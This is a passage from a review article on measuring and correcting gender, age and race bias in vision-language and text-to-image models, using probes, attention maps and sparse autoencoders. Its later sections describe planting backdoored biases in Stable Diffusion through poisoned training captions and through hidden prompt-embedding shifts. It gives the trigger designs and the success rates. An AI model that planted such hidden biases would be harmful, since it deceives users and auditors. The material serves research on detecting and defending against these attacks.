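|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
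| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The models mostly guessed male, even for jobs that women usually do. Women make up 92% of hairdressers in the US, but the models guessed male for 88 to 97% of the hairdresser images. The guesses also didn't simply follow occupational stereotypes. Both Qwen models guessed female for about 40% of pilots, but for only 12% of hairdressers and 2% of cleaners. One possible reason is that Gemini drew some figures with a more masculine build than others, and the people checking the images didn't notice.

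Marin-Llobet and colleagues tried to rule out such artefacts by testing ten real photographs of construction workers and ten of nurses. Across the layers, the scores for real and generated images of construction workers had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation for nurses was 0.64, which was not statistically significant, and the nurse photographs included doctors. They did not check hairdressers or florists, for whom the male guesses are most surprising.

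The association scores often did not match the guessed gender. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the middle layers leaned female, with a normalised score of about +25 to +40%. That lean dropped sharply toward the last layer and in several cases became male. For nurses and makeup artists, the female lean peaked at +50 to +80% and partly remained. For firefighters and construction workers, the male lean persisted or grew through the whole network. No occupation that leaned male in the middle layers received mostly female guesses. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers filter out female associations but let male ones through.

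The grouping pools the four models, which hides some differences between them. For example, preschool teachers count as a mismatch between encoding and answer, but both Qwen models guessed female for most of them.

The base version of Qwen2-VL, which has not been tuned to follow instructions, showed the same asymmetry with a milder collapse, so tuning appears to have strengthened the asymmetry in this model without creating it. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave the tuned model the name of an occupation without an image, the female lean for "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" grew toward the last layer. They infer that the collapse is specific to the visual pathway. But the comparison is between word tokens and image patches, which late layers may process differently for reasons unrelated to gender.

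### Whether the projection could cause the collapse

In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues updated their paper with information relevant to these curves. They had found "hub neighbours", a few word vectors that become the nearest match for most patches whatever the image shows. The hubs caused drops in the share of interpretable patches in three models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models in the gender study. Rescaling each dimension of the vectors removed the hubs.

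If such hubs made 12 of the 20 nearest gender words male for every patch in a late layer, every image would score (8 − 12)/20 = −0.2. Occupations that lean female would no longer appear to, while those that lean male still would, much like the reported filter. The control with shuffled labels would not reveal this, because random labels on the same 20 words would give an average score of about zero.

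This is only a possibility, because Krojer and colleagues found the hubs among words from captions and did not test the gender list. The collapse also appeared in all four models, though it was mildest in LLaVA. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how sensitive their curves are to the projection. Scoring empty scenes in the late layers would be a simple check, because male hubs would make those scenes score as male too.

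### Changing the activations

Two interventions by Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not depend on the projection. For the first, they computed a direction d of length 1 from the average embedding of the male words to that of the female words. They then removed it from every image patch h in layer 16 of Qwen2-VL:

h ← h − (h · d) d.

The share of female guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. With 20 images per occupation, only the drop for nurses, from 13 images to 6, is large enough to be much evidence of a real change. Firefighters stayed at 0% female. Removing d should erase information along that direction that favors male guesses as well as information that favors female ones, so the male guesses apparently do not depend on d. This would be consistent with the model guessing male by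 default, without needing evidence from the image.

For the second intervention, they took the difference between activations for visibly female and visibly male people and added it to the patches. They used 30 images for each of three occupations that leaned female in the models' internal representations but got mostly male answers. As they increased the strength, the share of female guesses rose from about 22% to 100% for Qwen2-VL and reached about 97% for LLaVA. A random vector of the same length changed almost nothing. Adding the female vector in the late layers had no effect, but activations there are several times larger, so the same vector makes a smaller relative change.

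These results are good evidence that gender information in the middle layers can influence the answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not locate a filter in the late layers. The added female signal passed through those same layers, so any filter must let a strong enough signal through. The evidence is also limited because the word list treats gender as binary and covers only English, and the removal experiment used only one model. Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not offer the second intervention as a correction, since answering "female" every time only replaces one default with another.

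An association that never appears in the model's answer could still affect other systems that reuse the activations, such as image search. In a preliminary test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of the ambiguous images in a small gallery of clearly gendered ones. For florists and preschool teachers, about 70 to 80% of the neighbours were female. However, the gallery showed women in indoor service settings and men doing physical work outdoors, so the images may have matched on scenery rather than gender.

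### Overlapping attention maps

A third method uses an image generator's cross-attention weights, which link regions of the image to words in the prompt. Summing a word's weights over layers and denoising steps gives a heat map for that word. Researchers can also make a map for a word that was not in the prompt, by computing the word's key and comparing it with the queries of the image regions. This map shows where the word would have attracted attention, though the word itself cannot have influenced the image.

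Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, compared the map for an occupation with the map for the word "gender" or "race". They kept the strongest 30% of each map and divided the area that the two masks share by the total area that they cover:

IoU = area in both masks / area in at least one mask.

Researchers generated 100 faces for each of 20 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average overlap was 0.363 for gender and 0.414 for race, which they interpret as entanglement between the occupation and the protected attribute.

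Chakraborty and colleagues give no chance level for comparison, but two unrelated masks that each cover 30% of an image share 9% of it on average and together cover 51%, which gives an overlap of about 0.18. The chance level should be higher for a portrait, since the maps for many words about people will highlight the face. When they compared the map for "race" with those for other words, the overlap was 0.40 with "ethnicity" but still 0.25 with "language". A high overlap between "nurse" and "gender" may therefore mean only that both are visible in the nurse's face. It also cannot show whether the model associates nurses with women or men.

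Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the overlap reveals bias that doesn't show up in counts. Fair Diffusion, a correction that alternates the requested gender, reduced the average gap between the shares of men and women from 0.59 to 0.14, while the overlap rose from 0.363 to 0.393. But across the 20 occupations in the uncorrected model, the overlap and the gender gap had a correlation of about −0.3. Journalists had a high overlap of 0.434 and almost equal shares of men and women. Mechanics had the lowest overlap, 0.175, and a gap of 0.88. Hidden bias could explain the high overlap for journalists but not the low overlap for mechanics, so the overlap probably measures something other than the bias that shows up in counts.

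Probes and attention maps also give different results for the same network. The overlap was lowest near the U-Net's bottleneck, at 0.15 to 0.19, which is about chance level. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that occupation and gender partly separate there. But Zaleska and colleagues' probes detected gender best in the middle of the network, so a low overlap does not mean that gender is absent. Zaleska and colleagues add that a neutral prompt contains no gender word for cross-attention to draw on, so cross-attention maps may miss how gender emerges from the random noise.

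BiasMap also includes a correction that reduces the overlap during generation. It replaces the sharp masks with soft ones, because a program cannot compute useful gradients through a hard cut-off. At each denoising step, it calculates the soft overlap E and adjusts the predicted noise:

ε̂ = ε + λ · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇E.

Here ε is the prediction after classifier-free guidance, ∇E is the gradient of the overlap with respect to the noisy image, and λ sets the strength. In one example, the adjustment moved the map for "architect" away from the face and toward professional objects.

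At λ = 100, the overlap fell to 0.215 for gender and 0.250 for race. The method directly minimises overlap, so that measure should improve, and the change in the gender gap is more informative. That gap fell only from 0.59 to 0.48, equivalent to a change from about an 80/20 split to about 74/26. The race gap fell substantially, from 0.82 to 0.38. Combining the method with Fair Diffusion left the gender gap at 0.16, no better than with Fair Diffusion alone. The paper's summary gives an overlap of 0.189 for that combination, but its results for the individual occupations average 0.30.

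### Prompts that combine several concepts

Most of these measurements concern one occupation at a time. In "an assistant wearing a pink hat", the hat may bring in a gender association of its own. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, tried to measure how much of the association comes from the main noun and how much from the words around it. For each gender, they averaged the embeddings of 1,000 generated images to get a reference p. Each word cᵢ then receives a weight that depends on its similarity to both the main noun cₘ and the reference:

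wᵢ = exp((cos(cₘ, cᵢ) + cos(p, cᵢ)) / τ),

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The share B that comes from the context is the sum of the weights of the context words divided by the sum for all the selected words, including the noun. The bias adherence score is the distance of B from 0.5, for whichever gender gives the larger distance. It is zero when noun and context contribute equally, so it measures an imbalance between them and does not say which gender the prompt favours.

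The score also depends on the number of words. Suppose τ is 1 and "assistant" has a similarity of 0.3 to the female reference. "Pink" and "hat" each have a similarity of 0.4 to "assistant", and similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the reference. B is then 0.57, which is 0.07 above the value for an equal contribution, 0.5. Adding "wool", with similarities of 0.4 to "assistant" and 0.3 to the reference, raises B to 0.65 and roughly doubles that distance, although "wool" is no closer to the female reference than "assistant" is. Li and colleagues choose which words to include, so comparisons between prompts of different lengths need care.

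They found that context in the images had large effects. Adding a scarf raised the gender skew for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, on a scale where 0 is an even split. A briefcase reduced the skew for secretaries and other occupations that lean female. Green hats increased it for assistants but reduced it for farmers and guards. Their correction method worked better when it started from the association score. This supports the score indirectly, whereas a direct test would check whether the score predicts these shifts in gender skew.

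Li and colleagues also tried removing the direction of "woman" from selected words in "an assistant wearing a pink hat". Removing it from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone barely changed the gender of the person in the image. Removing it from the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced male features. They attribute the difference to information leaking between neighbouring words, so a gender association can survive in one word after being removed from another. When they removed the direction from both phrases at once, the model drew a hat with no person, because "woman" also carries the meaning "human".

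## Experiments that change internal features to change the output

A direction in a model's activations, such as the one for "woman", represents several concepts at once. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split activations into smaller parts, hoping to change the parts related to gender without changing the rest of the image.

Changing an activation also gives stronger evidence than reading it with a probe. In an intervention, a researcher generates an image twice from the same prompt and random noise, but alters some activations in the second run. The runs are otherwise identical, so the alteration must have caused any difference between the images. However, a large enough change to almost any activation will affect the image, so the researcher still needs to check two things: a random alteration of the same size should have less effect on gender, and the altered image should still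 look normal.

### How DiffLens works

Shi and colleagues developed DiffLens, a method that changes activations at the bottleneck of a U-Net. They tested it on Stable Diffusion and on P2, a model that generates faces without a prompt.

The first step is to train the autoencoder. Its encoder takes the vector of bottleneck activations h, computes a value for each of several thousand features, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from those few features:

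s = TopK(W_enc(h − b)),

ĥ = W_dec s + b.

Training adjusts the matrices and the constant vector b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers hope that allowing only a few features to be active at once will make each one represent one recognisable thing. For Stable Diffusion, Shi and colleagues trained 5,120 features on 100,000 generated images. Suppose an encoder has only four features, with values 0.2, 3.1, 0.4 and 1.8, and k is 2. Then s is (0, 3.1, 0, 1.8), and the decoder adds 3.1 times the second feature's vector and 1.8 times the fourth's to b.

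Next, DiffLens selects the features related to an attribute. A small classifier F estimates the probability of a class, such as "male", from the activations. The attribution score of feature i is

S_i = (s_i − s′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂s_i dα.

Here s′ is a baseline, which is all zeros for P2 and depends on the input for Stable Diffusion. As α rises from 0 to 1, all features move from the baseline to their actual values, and the integral averages how strongly the classifier responds to feature i along the way.

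The average matters because a classifier's output barely changes once its probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose the probability of "male" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the value of one feature. As s rises from 0 to 4, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.98. The slope at the end is only 0.018, so multiplying it by 4 would give the feature a score of 0.07. The integral gives 0.48, the full rise in probability. Shi and colleagues add up these scores over 1,000 generated images and all denoising steps, then keep the 30 highest-scoring features.

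Finally, DiffLens multiplies the selected features by a factor β or adds β to them, and passes only the difference back to the network:

h ← h + W_dec(s_new − s).

Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct therefore stays in h. In the example, a β of 1.5 would raise the second feature from 3.1 to 4.65, so h would gain 1.55 times that feature's vector.

To balance an attribute, the program picks a class at random, with equal probabilities, and changes the features of that class. The even split comes partly from this random draw. A balanced result shows that changing the features can move a face into the chosen class, but not that the model itself is no longer biased.

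### Results for gender, age and race

In their main test on Stable Diffusion, Shi and colleagues used each method to generate 500 face images for each of four occupations: doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist. The table shows each method's fairness discrepancy, which measures how far the results are from equal shares, averaged over the four occupations.

| Method | Gender (2 groups) | Age (3 groups) | Race (4 groups) |
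|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Latent Editing | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| H-Distribution | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

Latent Editing and Latent Direction add learned vectors at the bottleneck, H-Distribution guides generation with a classifier, and fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

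For gender, DiffLens moved the average split from about 90/10 to about 53/47. Its lead over fine-tuning is smaller than the chance variation expected with 500 images per occupation. The comparison also somewhat favours DiffLens, because it ran separately for each attribute, while a single fine-tuned model handled all three.

The result for race is much weaker. If one group dominated and the other three were equally common, a discrepancy of 0.558 would mean a share of 73% for the largest group, and 0.401 would still mean 60%. Shi and colleagues suggest that racial categories are hard to define and measure, and that imbalanced data may make learning unstable. Those difficulties can't be the whole explanation, because they also affected Latent Direction and fine-tuning, which did far better. Another possible reason is that multiplying a feature has no effect when its value is zero, so scaling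 would change little if the features for a rare group were seldom active.

Balancing gender with DiffLens did not reduce image quality. Shi and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real photographs and is lower when the two collections are more alike. DiffLens lowered the FID from 120.1 to 112.8, while fine-tuning raised it to 161.5. Part of DiffLens's improvement may come from the balancing itself, since a more varied set of faces can resemble a varied photo collection more closely without any single face looking more realistic.

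Four occupations are a narrow test, and at least two of them came from the list that supplied occupations for training the autoencoder. The prompt search by Plitsis and colleagues has shown that other prompts can skew a model corrected with this method.

*Debias Anything* (2026) reproduced the scores of the uncorrected Stable Diffusion model but copied the DiffLens scores from the original paper, so it confirms only the uncorrected model's scores. Its own method used much less advance information about gender, age and race, and reached a discrepancy of 0.20 for each. This is worse than DiffLens for gender and age but better for race.

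### The autoencoder and the attribution score

Shi and colleagues also tested the two main parts of DiffLens separately, for gender in the P2 face model. They changed either ordinary neurons or autoencoder features, and selected which ones to change by either activity or attribution score. Without correction, the discrepancy was 0.226. Similarity in the table is the CLIP similarity between an image before and after the change.

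| What they changed | Selection rule | Discrepancy | Similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Activation | 0.190 | 0.806 | 34.3 |
| Autoencoder features | Activation | 0.303 | 0.939 | 32.7 |
| Neurons | Attribution | 0.072 | 0.860 | 41.7 |
| Autoencoder features | Attribution | 0.002 | 0.948 | 31.9 |

Most of the balancing came from using the attribution score, while the autoencoder kept the images closer to the originals. Selecting the most active autoencoder features produced more skewed images than applying no correction, so a sparse autoencoder isn't enough without a good way to choose among its features.

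But the results on the face model don't show that the autoencoder is necessary. Latent Editing, which doesn't use one, reached a discrepancy of 0.003, with a similarity of 0.947 and a better FID of 29.9. With the 10,000 images Shi and colleagues generated, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.006 on average, so the difference between 0.002 and 0.003 is meaningless. DiffLens's advantage appears in Stable Diffusion, for which they did not report the same breakdown.

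### Gender features in the text encoder

A sparse autoencoder can also operate on the prompt before the image network receives it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, introduced such a method, called SAE Debias. They trained autoencoders on CLIP's embeddings of 257,478 short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations and with a gender inferred from the pronouns. For each occupation P, they subtracted the average feature values of the women's biographies from those of the men's:

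Δ(P) = μ_male(P) − μ_female(P).

For an occupation outside the list, the method mixes the stored differences, giving more weight to those most similar to the new job word. It then shifts the embedding z of the job word before generation:

z ← z + W_dec(γ · Δ(P)),

where γ is a small negative number. As written, this formula moves every occupation toward the female average. That should help for plumbers but make the skew worse for nurses.

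The effect on gender-neutral prompts was small. Wu and colleagues generated ten images for each of 83 occupations and averaged the share of whichever gender was more common. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this share fell from 85.18% to 83.49%, a difference of 14 images out of 830. A balanced model would score about 62% on this measure, because ten images usually don't split evenly. The method did make the model more accurate when the prompt named a gender, reducing the share of wrong-gender images from 0.84% to 0.06%.

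Skew fell more in SDXL, by over 6%, but the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, also fell, from 13.79 to 10.25. The error score for prompts that named a gender rose from 0 to 1.81.

One comparison in the paper casts doubt on whether the gender features produced the improvement. Wu and colleagues replaced the difference between men and women with the average of all biographies for the occupation, which does not isolate gender. The average reduced skew about as well as the gender difference did. Skew was 81.52% with the average and 81.93% with the gender difference in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 82.77% and 82.53% in version 2.1. However, the average made the model draw the wrong gender more often.

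Wu and colleagues call their method model-agnostic, meaning that it does not depend on a particular image generator. The procedure carries over to other models with CLIP text encoders, but the learned features carry over less well, since they used autoencoders of different sizes for Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. A developer with a new text encoder would have to train another autoencoder.

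### Features in diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so a researcher must first find which layers to change. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 by copying activations between two runs. Both runs began from the same noise, and their prompts named the same occupation but differed in gender or race. During the early denoising steps, the researchers replaced the image activations of one layer in the first run with those from the second, then measured how closely the finished picture resembled the second run's.

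The effect was strongest at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but the experiment measured the resemblance of the whole image, and copying a layer can transfer layout and lighting as well as gender. Classifying the gender of the person in each altered image would be a more direct test. Chen and colleagues think the earliest of these layers set the coarse structure of the picture. Their correction adds learned vectors at the selected layers, without using a sparse autoencoder.

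They also propose that bias in a transformer reinforces itself, because the emerging image can influence the text tokens, which then influence the image again. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text activations for a neutral prompt quickly became more similar to those for the stereotyped version than to those for the opposite one. This result comes from measuring the activations without changing them, and a text embedding that was closer to the stereotyped version from the start could produce the same pattern. Preventing the text tokens from attending to the image would test whether this feedback occurs.

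Sparse autoencoders can steer diffusion transformers, though the best evidence comes from objects rather than people. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two transformer models and tested 1,000 edits, such as turning a dress red or a table wooden. Changing a single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement gained by applying the full difference in activations between the original and desired images. The researchers tried several strengths for each edit and chose the best, so a user with one fixed setting would probably get a smaller improvement.

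Xu and colleagues also found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still have few usable features. One autoencoder accounted for 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features were active in a sample of 256,000 image tokens. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an autoencoder has a separate feature for gender or race.

### Names, retraining and the classifier

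Shi and colleagues named some of the DiffLens features by looking at how faces changed when they altered each one. The names included "short hair", "mustache", "side pose" and "head down". "Side pose" was linked to both gender and age, because it often appeared in images of older men. Shi and colleagues concede that the features may not match human concepts exactly. As evidence that the features are distinct from one another, they report an average cosine similarity of 0.04 between feature vectors, but random vectors with a thousand dimensions would average about 0.03 in absolute value.

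A wrong name wouldn't invalidate the results, since DiffLens selects features by attribution score. But the names do raise a concern that if the method makes a face count as male by strengthening short hair and a moustache, it could equalise the shares of men and women while making the depictions of both more stereotyped. Researchers can at least check the visible effect by having people label the images without knowing which ones were altered. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) used this design for edits of objects and colours. In the experiments with three annotators, pairs of annotators agreed well (kappas of 0.71 to 0.80).

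A second autoencoder trained on the same activations may also find different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders trained on a language model shared just 30% of their features when only their random starting weights differed. Top-k autoencoders, the type DiffLens uses, depended more on the starting weights than an older type did.

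Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that much higher consistency is possible. When they matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible, top-k autoencoders reached an average similarity of about 0.80 on language-model activations. This figure measures something different from the earlier one, which counts matching features. Song and colleagues also give mathematical conditions, including exact reconstruction, under which top-k training must recover the same features. The Stable Diffusion autoencoder in DiffLens does not meet the exact-reconstruction condition, because its reconstructions sometimes lose parts of the background.

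Correcting the output doesn't require a unique set of features, since two different sets could both balance it. The objection matters more for the claim that DiffLens found the model's own mechanism of bias. That claim would be more convincing if several separately trained autoencoders led to the same features.

The attribute classifier also influences which features DiffLens finds. For Stable Diffusion, Shi and colleagues trained it on images generated from prompts such as "a male old Indian person". If the model draws men with short hair, the classifier can learn short hair as a sign of "male", and features for short hair will then get higher attribution scores. The score measures a feature's effect on the classifier's prediction, not on the finished image, so only the later intervention tests whether the feature changes the image.

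The P2 experiments used the same outside classifier, FairFace, to label the training images and to evaluate the results. If FairFace relied on a misleading cue, that cue could both guide the correction and make it look successful. Human labels on the corrected faces would help rule this out.

### Whether a feature that changes the output caused the skew

DiffLens shows that strengthening certain features can change a person's perceived gender. Like the interventions by Zaleska and colleagues, this does not show that those features caused the model to draw mostly male doctors in the first place. The text embedding could already contain the bias, and the bottleneck could simply pass it on.

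*DifFRACT* shows how a correction can miss an earlier cause. Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1 [schnell], which often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. They traced how earlier features influence later ones using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. A feature in the image stream became active on red areas, but part of its input came from features on the words "stop sign".

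Across eight prompts with unusual colours, each run from 30 random starts, the unmodified model drew the requested colour 36% of the time. Suppressing the red image feature raised this to 56%, and also suppressing three associated text features raised it to 82%. The red feature therefore affected the output, but suppressing it alone left much of the problem. Similarly, a feature for male faces could be the last step in an association that begins with the word "doctor", although these experiments did not test images of people.

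The larger intervention also destroyed the object in 14% of the images. Choosing the three companion features by how often they were active together with the red one gave the requested colour 77% of the time, not significantly different from the tracing method's 82%. Tracing was therefore not clearly better at finding the features that mattered, though it destroyed the object less often.

An intervention that has no effect can also be misleading. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that seemed to suppress cats when the prompt asked for a dog. Reversing it alone never produced a cat in 36 attempts, but reversing it while weakening the dog features turned the dog into a cat in 36% of images. Timing also mattered. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat in 72% of images when done in the first two of four denoising steps, but never when done in the last two. A researcher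 who changed a gender feature on its own, or too late, could wrongly conclude that it doesn't affect the output.

To test whether a feature causes the original skew, a researcher has to remove its usual influence without pushing the image toward another group. The researcher could replace the feature's value for "doctor" with its value for a prompt whose images are already balanced. If the pictures of doctors then became more balanced, the feature would be part of the cause. If they stayed mostly male, the model would be able to produce the skew without the feature's usual influence.

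## Experiments that plant a bias on purpose

Some researchers plant a bias in a model themselves so that they know its cause and target from the start, rather than having to infer the cause from a finished model. They can then measure how far the association moved, and test whether people notice the bias and whether a detector finds it. A successful experiment shows that a certain change is enough to bias a model, though biases that nobody planted may arise in other ways.

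Researchers have planted biases by altering the training data, which changes the model's weights, and by shifting the prompt's embedding each time someone uses the model, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### Altered training data

In *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2025) tuned models on images that showed a chosen trait, with captions that contained certain ordinary words but did not mention the trait. The models therefore learned to add the trait whenever a prompt contained those words. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

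For each planted trait, the researchers generated 6,000 images from varied prompts and had a vision-language model check for it. In Stable Diffusion 2, the share of images showing a dark-skinned person rose from 18.2% in the unmodified model to 80.8% in the modified one. The share showing a planted item of clothing rose from 6.9% to 47.4%, and the share with a planted background colour rose from 13.5% to 50.2%. The checking model agreed with human raters on 97.6% of images for skin tone and 90.4% for clothing, so labelling errors can't explain increases of this size.

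In these three tests, the images still matched their prompts, and a CLIP-based score of the match, with values near 20, changed by no more than 0.1. This is not very surprising, because a prompt that doesn't mention skin tone fits a dark-skinned person as well as a light-skinned one. The score measures whether the model still followed instructions, not whether the change was hard to see. Anyone who counted skin tones would have noticed a rise from 18% to 81%.

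The planted associations also affect prompts that don't fully match the intended wording. In a gender test on SDXL, prompts with only part of that wording produced women in 59.7% of images, compared with 14.7% for the unmodified model. An ordinary occupation audit could detect such a side effect even if the auditors didn't know that anyone had tampered with the model.

When Naseh and colleagues trained the altered models further on clean images, the planted traits became less common but still appeared more often than before the bias was planted. Someone who builds on a biased model can therefore inherit its bias even after substantial further training.

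### A shift in the prompt's embedding

An attribute direction can also be used to plant a bias. In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for emotional tone from the average difference between neutral prompts and their slanted versions. A small extra network adjusts this direction to suit each prompt and adds it to the prompt's embedding before the embedding reaches the image generator. The attack doesn't change the user's words or the generator's weights.

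Depending on the scene, a negative shift might make a person frown, change their posture or darken the background. Huang and colleagues showed a vision-language model pairs of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and asked whether the second was more positive, more negative or similar in tone. It chose "more negative" for 80.2% of the altered images, compared with 14.4% in the control condition. The CLIP score for the match between image and prompt barely changed, from 0.3633 to 0.3637.

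The 14.4% reflects mistakes by the judge, not the share of gloomy images that the unmodified model produces. The two images in the control condition were identical, so any answer other than "similar" was wrong. Reversing the direction gives better evidence. With a positive shift, the judge called 83.7% of the altered images more positive and 14.6% more negative, which a general tendency to see differences would not explain.

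Twenty-four people also compared original and altered images. When asked which image was more likely to contain a planted bias, they chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, and were unsure the rest of the time. But when asked which image looked more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%. People could see the difference in mood once they knew what to look for, but did not recognise it as tampering. The study did not measure whether the images changed anyone's attitudes.

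Results for people in SDXL were much less clear. The judge rated 35.1% of the negatively shifted images more negative and 33.4% more positive. It also rated 46.9% of the identical control images more positive, which Huang and colleagues attribute to SDXL's cheerful default style. But identical images can't differ in mood, so an unreliable judge is a more likely explanation.

The paper's main measurements all concern emotion. For gender, culture and religion, it shows only example images, so the size of those effects is unknown. Two existing debiasing methods left the share of "more negative" judgements at 78.2% and 79.6%, but one of them removes the directions of particular words, so it is poorly suited to a mood spread across a whole sentence. These methods might do better against a planted gender bias.

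Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining*, used similar vector arithmetic both to plant associations and to balance groups of people. They tested the planted associations only on animals and vehicles. With the association at full strength, a classifier recognised the planted object in 90 to 100% of the images, depending on the pair.

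The researchers also tried to balance gender, age and race in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images of people. In a test with 100 random starts, an adjustment for age raised the share of people classified as old from 10% to 47%. It also reduced the share of white people from 23% to 15%, a sign that age and race were entangled. A further adjustment brought the share of white people back to 24%, but the share of women ended at 55%, up from 50%.

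Before correction, 75% of the images in a smaller test with 20 random starts showed women, compared with half in the larger test. Part of the gender skew that Vice and colleagues corrected in the smaller test may have been chance. They also tuned the shifts on the same random starts they used to report the results, so the balance might not hold for new images.

### Planted biases as a test of metrics

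Researchers can plant a known bias in a model to check whether a metric responds to it. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) did this for three metrics later used in the audit of 103 models: distribution bias, hallucination and miss rate. They made a moderately biased and a strongly biased version of each of four image generators, favouring three food and drink brands. The moderate version showed a brand when certain words appeared in the prompt, and the strong version could show one even without those words.

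They then ran a targeted audit, in which every prompt concerned a product linked to a planted brand, and a general audit, in which only 2.4% of the prompts did. The table shows the distribution measure, for which a smaller value should mean more bias.

| Generator | Targeted: unmodified | Targeted: moderate | Targeted: strong | General: unmodified | General: moderate | General: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
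| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Kandinsky | 10.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 10.4 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 14.9 |

In the targeted audit, the measure fell with each increase in bias for all four generators. In the general audit, it showed no consistent trend, and the strongly biased version of DeepFloyd-IF looked the least biased of all twelve models. Vice and colleagues explain that the unmodified models' outputs were already heavily skewed toward men, so a planted bias could change the direction of the skew without increasing its overall size.

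Hallucination and the miss rate rose with the planted bias in both audits. But some of the strongly biased models had stopped following their prompts. Kandinsky's miss rate in the general audit rose from 0.4% to 84.5%, which any user would notice. The biases that Naseh and colleagues planted would probably not raise the miss rate, because their images still showed what the prompt requested.

The list of depicted objects was more informative than the distribution measure calculated from it. In the general audit of the moderately biased Stable Diffusion 1.5, "cup" appeared 223 times and "green" 212 times, compared with about 30 times each in the unmodified model. Vice and colleagues connect both words to one of the planted brands. An auditor would need access to the unmodified model to make this comparison, because a count of 212 for "green" is not suspicious by itself.

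### AutoDebias

In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tried to detect and then remove planted associations. They created 17 altered copies of Stable Diffusion 2, each with a different planted trait. Three of the traits concerned gender, race and age, and the rest were details such as hairstyles, hats and tattoos.

For a suspect prompt, a vision-language model examines a few generated images, lists recurring attributes that the prompt did not request, and suggests alternatives to each. The program keeps an attribute only if it appears in at least three images and

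share of images showing it − expected share > 0.6.

If a bandana appears in 9 of 10 images and its expected share is 5%, the difference is 0.85 and the program flags it. This threshold suits unusual objects better than gender. If an auditor expects half the people to be men, even a model that draws only men exceeds that share by just 0.5, which is too little for the program to flag.

AutoDebias detected biases with 91.6% accuracy when given ten images per case, and 68.1% when given three. OpenBias, an earlier detector that uses a language model to propose possible biases from captions, scored 31.1% on demographic traits and headwear, the only categories for which Cai and colleagues list its scores. AutoDebias averaged about 97% on those two categories.

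The test was easier than a real search would be, because human annotators had selected images that clearly showed the planted trait and AutoDebias started from prompts already suspected of producing biased images. The program does not need a description of the trait in advance, but someone has to supply the suspect prompts.

To remove an association, the program trains the model further. It uses CLIP to score images generated from the suspect prompts, and the training pushes the model away from the planted trait and toward the suggested alternatives. Some training steps use ordinary captioned images to help preserve image quality. The evaluation then used three vision-language models to estimate how often the planted trait still appeared.

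| Planted trait | Before removal, range across judges | After: Qwen2.5-VL | After: Llama 3.2 | After: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 85–91% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Race | 95–100% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 43.3% |
| Age | 95–100% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |
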